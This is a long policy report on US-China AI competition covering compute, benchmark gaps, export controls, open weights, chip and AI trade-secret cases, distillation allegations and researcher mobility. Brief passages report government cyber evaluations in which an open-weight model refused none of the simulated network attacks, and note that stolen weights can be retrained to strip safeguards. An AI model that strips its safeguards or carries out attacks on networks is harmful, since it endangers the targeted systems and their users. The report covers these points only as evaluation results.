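ChinaTalk raises DeepSeek's reported chip-hours by half in its own estimates, because a company under export controls has reasons to report a low number. That adjustment is a guess, and Epoch AI's estimate of the arithmetic used in training suggests that the reported hours are at least possible, since it implies that the chips ran at about 17% of their peak 8-bit speed. A larger omission is that the reported hours cover only the final run. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese training and experiments use about 298 million H100e-hours a year, more than 100 times the V3 run.

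CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. Press reports put its training cost at $4.6 million. In a public question session, Moonshot's staff likewise replied that the figure was not official and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost. They added that they trained on H800s and had fewer chips than their American competitors.

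DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was even more direct, telling a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He thought the best Chinese developers might need up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. In its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having used less training compute than its leading competitors. These companies had little to gain by admitting that they were behind, though developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weakness.

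### Measures of the American lead

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Stanford HAI | User votes, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 on writing software exploits, July 2026 | 32.2% against 76.2% |
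| AISI | Open-weight models on hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro in simulated attacks, December 2026 | About 4 months |

The 2.7% looks small mainly because of its unit. It comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. Only the difference of 39 points has a meaning:

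chance that a user prefers the American model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 56%

Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing that prediction. Votes also measure which answer people like in an ordinary chat, where a weaker model often does well enough. Stanford HAI itself warns that developers may tune models to do well on Arena. Other percentages have similar problems. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, which is Chinese state media.

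The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the unit. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about two months behind, but on CAISI's it was eight. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

Fitting these numbers to all the results gives each model one ability score, which weights five fields equally. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because both had nearly reached the top of the scale. V4 did worse than GPT-5.5 on harder or unpublished tests. It solved 44% of the tasks in a private software benchmark, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and scored 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 79%.

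CAISI's figure deserves more weight than one based on tests that the developer picked, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and developers can't train on its unpublished questions. This is true even though outsiders can't check those questions and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer.

The largest gap in the table comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with points for each stage they reached. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company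 network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so those models' scores reflect their full ability rather than what the public could use.

A gap of 44 percentage points could reflect a delay of only a few months. Britain's AISI found that two American models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. A developer four to seven months behind would score far lower until it made a similar jump. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the delay directly by finding the older closed model that each open-weight model matched. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, open-weight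 models had been six to ten months behind.

The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. It reports that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, and concludes that the gap has "broadly held". According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi completed one of the networks in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that either model is better. Neither completed the hardest network.

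All these tests compare models that outsiders can use. American developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese developers may too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese models trail American ones by a measured four to eight months, much less than the gap in compute alone would suggest. Because 8-bit compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a country with a fifth of the American total is where the United States was about 20 months ago. Chinese developers make up the difference by using efficient methods, drawing on published research and, American companies allege, training on the outputs of American models.

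Chinese companies behave as though more chips would help them. They pay three times last year's price for H200 servers, rent about a million H100e abroad and tell interviewers that they lack chips. This is evidence against reading the short lag as a sign that the controls failed, because that reading assumes Chinese models would be about as far behind without controls. A better argument for failure is that the controls didn't keep enough chips away. Two thirds of China's compute came through gaps in the rules. Of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies smuggled or remotely used about 1.5 million, and another 400,000 are in chips such as the H800 and H20 that American designers built to fit under the limits.

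Supporters of the controls argue that they take effect with a delay. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal until October 2023, and the restrictions on renting chips began only in November 2026. Chinese models should fall further behind American ones as old chips wear out and American companies install far more new ones. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects the gap to reach as much as nine months, partly because of export controls. On this view, without the controls China would already have a smaller gap or be about to close it.

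The evidence so far doesn't show Chinese models falling further behind. Four years after the first controls, the gap in hacking ability measured by the British institute has narrowed from between 6 and 10 months to about four. Supporters of the controls can reasonably reply that the real test is only beginning, because they were so leaky before. But without a deadline, that argument could be used to excuse any result. If Chinese models are still only four months behind at the end of 2027, after a year of limits on renting chips, the argument will be hard to defend.

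A more cautious view is that nobody can isolate the effect of export controls on the gap between Chinese and American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs, espionage and the use of American models. The derived part grows when American models improve, so a steady lag could mean that Chinese developers are keeping pace by themselves or that American progress is helping them keep up. The controls also changed almost every year, and there is only one China to observe. Today's data would therefore fit either possibility, that the gap would have been much smaller without controls or that it would have been nearly the same.

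A rough calculation narrows the range a little. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia has made about two thirds of the world's 20 million H100e. If China had kept buying that share, it would have 2.6 to 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips, compared with the 1.9 million of foreign compute that it bought, smuggled or rented. Its total would rise from 2.8 million to between 3.5 and 4.2 million, an increase equal to three to five months of growth at the recent pace.

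The true effect could easily be outside that range. It could be smaller because, without the controls, China's share of Nvidia's sales might still have fallen as American companies raised their spending, and Huawei would have sold fewer chips. It could also be larger, because scattered and smuggled chips are harder to train on than a large legal cluster, and every chip sold to China in a shortage is one that an American company doesn't get. The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The controls deprived Chinese developers of compute that they wanted and could have used, but not of enough to keep them far from the frontier.

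### Controls and the turn to open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the top American models are closed. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) ask whether American controls encouraged this. They reason that a developer who might lose access to foreign chips or services has more use for a model that anyone can download, adapt and run locally.

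Researchers studied activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after four American measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the rules of December 2024. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make to work on it. After the measures, projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 forks a week from China and 0.012 from the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. To rule out a general rise in Chinese activity, the researchers compared these projects with others unrelated to language models.

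The study's method of identifying countries has a serious weakness. It assigns every fork made through hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours a day, including the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. The result may describe programmers outside the Americas more than Chinese programmers in particular.

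The study's windows also include other events, such as DeepSeek's release of V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's rules. A popular new open model is an obvious reason to copy language-model projects. The CHIPS Act mostly subsidised American factories, so it is a poor test of how people respond to losing access to chips. Jin and colleagues report an association and don't claim to have proved a cause.

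They also found that Chinese research on saving compute grew relative to American research after October 2022. But they compared numbers of papers, and China was publishing more AI papers overall, so some of that growth would have happened without any special interest in efficiency.

Chinese policy supported open software well before the controls, as the study acknowledges, and publishing weights has commercial advantages for a company little known abroad. A chip shortage adds another reason to publish, because a developer that can't serve millions of users itself can still gain a reputation by letting other companies run the model on their own hardware. The controls therefore probably added to the reasons Chinese companies already had for publishing weights.

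If they did, they also helped spread some of the abilities that Washington wants to restrict. A closed model's developer can block users or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. The British institute's testers still got it to attack their simulated networks, and it refused none of the tasks.

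## Theft of chip and AI secrets

"AI theft" can mean employees taking confidential files to a new job, outsiders copying a model's weights, or developers training their own models on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. Courts have convicted employees of chip and AI companies of stealing secrets, but seldom of doing so for a government. The best-documented losses of weights were leaks with no government involvement. The largest reported figures concern distillation, and most come from the companies that complain about it. Lawyers disagree about whether distillation is illegal.

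### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps chips run AI efficiently in its data centres, so he had lawful access to the designs. From May 2022 to spring 2023 he copied them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets in these documents into seven categories. They describe the computing system that trains models, but not the models themselves, and cover Google's TPU chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips, the software that assigns work to them and a custom network card.

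Less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. By May 2023 he was also running his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. One of its documents mentioned his experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

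Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference. It then searched its network logs and found the earlier uploads. The logs had contained evidence of the copying for 19 months, but nobody had looked for it. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was abroad. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

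In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors relied on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power, and on his plans to work with two state-controlled organisations.

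Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. Ding had finished copying the files by spring 2023, but the evidence that he meant to work with state bodies dated from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that he had continued the same scheme in December, when he downloaded the files to his laptop. Chhabria said they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors had alleged a benefit to the Chinese state but had not proved the intent that the law requires.

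The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). The judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), which may help explain the short sentence.

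Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, Zhisuan, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which had invested in it, and three related investment vehicles. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says that Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department didn't need to show that Ding had worked for Beijing. The department first used the law in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

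### TSMC, Samsung and ASML

In the best-known recent case at TSMC, secrets allegedly went to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers in August 2025 over secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron and allegedly asked two former colleagues for documents that would help his new employer win orders for etching machines. Prosecutors sought 14 years in prison for him under a law that protects Taiwan's key technologies. They later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and found no sign that the information had reached anyone else. Prosecutors did not allege that any foreign government was involved.

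South Korean cases have a much closer connection to China. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for giving DRAM manufacturing secrets to China's CXMT. That December prosecutors charged ten more people. They alleged that one researcher had copied about 600 manufacturing steps into a notebook before he joined CXMT, and that the company had also obtained SK Hynix technology through a supplier. In a separate case, Korean police accused a former executive of both Samsung and SK Hynix of using Samsung's designs at a memory plant in Chengdu.

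Both Korean investigations involve companies that Chinese local governments invested in, CXMT and the Chengdu company. The investments give officials an interest in the companies' success, but they don't prove that anyone in government ordered or knew of a theft. Distinguishing government investment from government involvement in theft is harder in China than elsewhere because public funds own part of so many chip companies.

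The ASML case began in Silicon Valley, where employees of one of ASML's American subsidiaries left to start a competitor, XTAL, and took software that corrects the patterns on lithography masks. A California court awarded ASML $845 million in 2019, but XTAL was already bankrupt. XTAL had ties to a Chinese company, and a Dutch newspaper described the affair as Chinese espionage. ASML's chief executive at the time rejected that description and blamed a handful of the company's own employees. He had a large Chinese business to protect, but the court also treated the case as commercial theft and made no finding against a government.

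### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September 2026. Police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he installed the device about two days before staff found it and that he had no permission to enter the room. The device's contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

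Alfozan faces one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

Nobody has charged him with espionage, and the case has no known connection to China. Prosecutors have pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also said that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and son, and that a Saudi military officer later rebooked the tickets. His lawyer replied that the officer was a relative by marriage and that the trip was due to visa problems, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports.

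A judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond in late November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer wrote in the request that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. They have since asked a judge to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

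### Why one file can be worth a training run

A trained model's weights contain the useful result of all the computing used to develop it. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and fits on a single commercial drive. Training it took about two months on 2,048 chips, but two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run it. Anyone who copied the weights of a secret model of that size could skip the final training run and all the failed experiments before it. They could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

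A thief who copied a model wouldn't get the training data, software or staff needed to build the next one, and would still need many chips to serve a large number of users. A stolen copy of a newly released model also loses value quickly. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a comparable model will probably be free to download before long. Unreleased models are more valuable targets.

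Two of the best-documented losses of model weights were leaks. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted it online about a week later. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. In 2023, an intruder read messages on an internal OpenAI forum but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models, the New York Times reported a year later. Public cases are a poor guide to the total number of losses, because a company may never notice that its weights have been copied and has little reason to announce it.

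In 2024, the research organisation RAND published the standard account of how to protect weights, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It defines five security levels (SL) by the type of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional who attacks easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
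| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, with the target as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, and paying outside specialists to test the defences. It also recommends limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This works because a model's answers contain far less data than its weights. If one copy of a model with 2.8 trillion weights serves 1,000 users at once and sends each of them 50 words a second, it sends out about 300 kilobytes a second. If that were the limit, a thief would need more than three months to copy the 2.8 terabytes of weights, compared with under 40 minutes over a connection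 of 10 gigabits a second.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could reach SL5 without years of work and help from national security agencies. The security measures required would also slow research, since the staff who improve a model need to work with its weights every day. A company in a close race may be reluctant to accept the delay, even though it could lose its entire lead to a theft.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

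In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker one (the student) to reproduce the answers. For each token of an answer, training reduces

loss = −ln(probability that the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's chosen token a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0. After training raises that probability to 50%, the loss is 0.7. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other possible tokens, which carry much more information. An outside customer normally gets only the text.

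In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models, in violation of its terms and its ban on use from China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Software agents, coding, image understanding |
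| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and use of software tools |

Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment details and information from other firms, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek earlier the same month, in a memo to the House committee on China. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through third parties. The memo gave no volume figure comparable to Anthropic's.

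None of the three Chinese companies immediately answered reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims. In September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had said that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such text deliberately. That explanation is plausible for a base model, since the web contains a lot of chatbot output, but it doesn't address Anthropic's claim about targeted questions from fake accounts.

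In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the companies' side in a White House memo. He wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He promised to share information with American developers and look for ways to hold the groups accountable. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless.

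### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice?

The dispute is over permission, because distillation itself is a standard technique. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledged in its accusation, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly lets others distil that model.

The clearest legal claim is breach of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. But the contract is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that signed up under a false name. Copyright offers little help, since the US Copyright Office doesn't register machine-written text without enough human authorship.

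Trade-secret law is less settled. It allows people to study a product they obtained lawfully and work out how it was made, and the answers Anthropic sells to any paying customer are hardly secret. But it also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and using thousands of fake accounts looks a lot like misrepresentation. A court would still have to decide whether a model's abilities are a secret when the company sells access to them.

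Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because the companies trained their models on books and websites without asking the authors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This weakens the companies' moral complaint more than their legal one, because an author's claim against Anthropic doesn't give MiniMax permission to open fake accounts. "Theft" is a poor description of paying for a model's answers and training on them, but if the allegations are true, "fraud" would be a fair description of using the fake accounts.

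### How much does copying explain?

Distillation can work. DeepSeek trained an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and the model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved only 47%.

By that standard, the volumes Anthropic reported range from modest to very large. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of 800,000 examples, while MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times that number. An exchange isn't necessarily a usable training example, though, and a few thousand well-chosen examples can be more useful than a million ordinary ones.

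Even 16 million exchanges can't replace the main stage of training. At 3,000 tokens each, they would contain 48 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the text that DeepSeek used for V3. A model trained on such exchanges also needs to be fairly capable already. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that weak models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style, which impressed human judges, but barely improved on tasks that the answers didn't cover. Chinese models' lower scores on unpublished tests are consistent with that pattern, but equally with a shortage of training compute, so they don't show how much the developers copied.

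Stolen documents help even less when the skill needed to use them is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded from published papers alone, and the successful ones all had personal contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

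Chipmaking depends on such skill at every step. If each of 600 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, 55% survive the whole process. At 99.5% per step, only 5% do. Engineers can write down the temperature and gas for each step in a notebook, but getting from 99.5% to 99.9% usually takes them months of adjusting their own machines. This makes the Korean cases more serious than Ding's, because the people who allegedly brought the documents to CXMT had also run the process at Samsung. Given CXMT's growth since then, its Korean recruits and their notes very likely saved it years.

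Ding had worked on Google's system too, but he had only a small start-up. To copy Google's TPU, he would also have needed the advanced foundry and fast memory that the export controls blocked. His documents on software might have been more useful to a large company such as Alibaba, but prosecutors didn't show that he gave them to one.

For AI models, copying probably supplements China's own work. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many of their methods, and developers elsewhere have used them successfully, which would be unlikely if the methods were only a cover for copying other models' answers. Distillation may well save a developer some months on particular skills, such as coding with software tools.

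### The China Initiative and the cost of suspicion

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021 and found charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft in only 19 of them. In many of the cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs from American grant agencies. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Nearly 90% of all defendants were of Chinese heritage.

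Several prosecutions of academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

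The perception had practical effects. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities in the months around the initiative's end. About 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% were avoiding new applications. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Still, the initiative's supporters have to weigh the loss of researchers who give up grants or move to China against the secrets it protected.

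Prosecutors still bring such cases, though no longer under the programme's name, and some of the same doubts remain. In April 2025 Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the case go ahead anyway. Law360 also reports that in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

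Cases against Chinese state companies have been difficult in a different way. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped economic espionage charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, after 15 years. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that the charges were dropped "with prejudice", so prosecutors can't bring them again. An individual in California is much easier to put on trial than a company in Sichuan, so most enforcement falls on individuals, whether or not a government backed them.

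Ding stole the files, and Google's checks missed him for a year and a half, which supporters of tough enforcement can cite. His nationality was never hidden from Google. The useful evidence was in his uploads, false badge records and second job, all of which a company can monitor for every employee. Extra scrutiny of Chinese staff would not have caught the engineers charged in Taiwan, who allegedly passed secrets to a Japanese supplier, and it would not have covered a Saudi engineer at OpenAI.

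## The competition for AI researchers

More of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to the best-known count. Few of them moved there from the United States. Chinese universities are educating a growing share of these researchers, and more of their graduates are staying in China. Meanwhile, the US government has made it harder for foreign researchers to come, and the Chinese government has made it harder for its own researchers to leave.

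### Why people matter as well as chips

Developers publish less about training than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. Even a detailed paper describes mostly what worked. An engineer who has run a large training project also remembers what failed, such as which mixtures of data made the model worse. They can also tell whether a jump in the error rate will correct itself or has ruined the run. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $4.8 million a day, so an engineer who recognises a failing run a week early saves about $34 million.

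Few people have experience with large AI training runs, because few companies can pay for them. Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each in 2025 to leave its competitors.

Li, a scholar at the Singapore institute RSIS, expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, but expects students and mid-career engineers to find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li told the broadcaster CNA, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026).

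### Where the leading researchers come from and work

The think tank MacroPolo began the longest-running count in 2020. It treated anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as a leading researcher. NeurIPS accepts only about a fifth to a quarter of submissions, so MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of the field. For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo picked 175 papers at random and looked up their 675 authors. It used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for their country of origin.

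MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that their data came from OpenReview, the conference's submission site, where researchers enter their own career histories.

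| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% |

Ma and Yang give slightly different figures for 2022, with 46% working in the United States and 27% in China. Differences of a few points between editions therefore mean little, but the change since 2019 is far larger.

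The American share fell, but the number of researchers in the United States may still have grown, because NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States grew by about 60% on Ma and Yang's figures, while the number in China more than tripled.

The United States still depends on foreign researchers far more than China does. About two thirds of the American-based researchers in the 2025 sample took their first degree abroad, compared with a few per cent of those in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and the Carnegie Endowment found that this share had risen by four points by 2025. Graduates of Chinese universities therefore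 probably outnumber graduates of American ones among the leading researchers in the United States.

In a separate analysis of NeurIPS 2025, The Economist similarly found that 51% of authors had begun their studies in China, up from 29% in 2019, 凤凰网 reports. Nearly 70% of the Chinese graduates had stayed in China, more than double the 2019 share, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

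China's advantage depends heavily on how broadly one defines a researcher. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio is only 1.2 to one. MacroPolo found the United States far ahead among the top 2% of researchers in 2022.

None of these counts is a good guide to who builds the most capable models, because the companies that build them publish selectively. The counts include a doctoral student with one accepted paper but may miss an engineer who has spent three years on secret training runs. The Economist also found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, well below the Chinese share among NeurIPS authors in the United States. According to a leaked list, half of the original team at Meta's Superintelligence Labs was Chinese.

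### The hundred who were already in America

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the same people over time, whereas counts at successive conferences compare different people. It followed the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost only about 2% of the group a year, during a pandemic and the worst US–China relations in decades. Similarly, earlier data from CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* showed that nine in ten Chinese graduates of American AI doctoral programs stayed for at least five years.

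The sample is small, so the true share that went to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Researchers are also classified by where their institution has its headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as working for an American institution.

Two of the ten founded companies, two took senior jobs at technology giants and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023.

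### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston looked up the 223 researchers credited on the Chinese company DeepSeek's first five main papers. They could trace 201, of whom 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones, according to the Hoover Institution, which published the study. Only 49 had held a research position in the United States, most of them for a year or less.

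The June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds two papers and brings the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had some American affiliation, and most are now in China. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them also returned to China.

The share trained wholly in China may be higher, because people with no traceable record are often young and have seldom worked abroad. If all 85 untraced authors had stayed in China, the figure would be 65%. But the core of the team looks more international. Of the 31 people who co-wrote all seven papers, Johnston and Zegart count only ten with purely Chinese careers.

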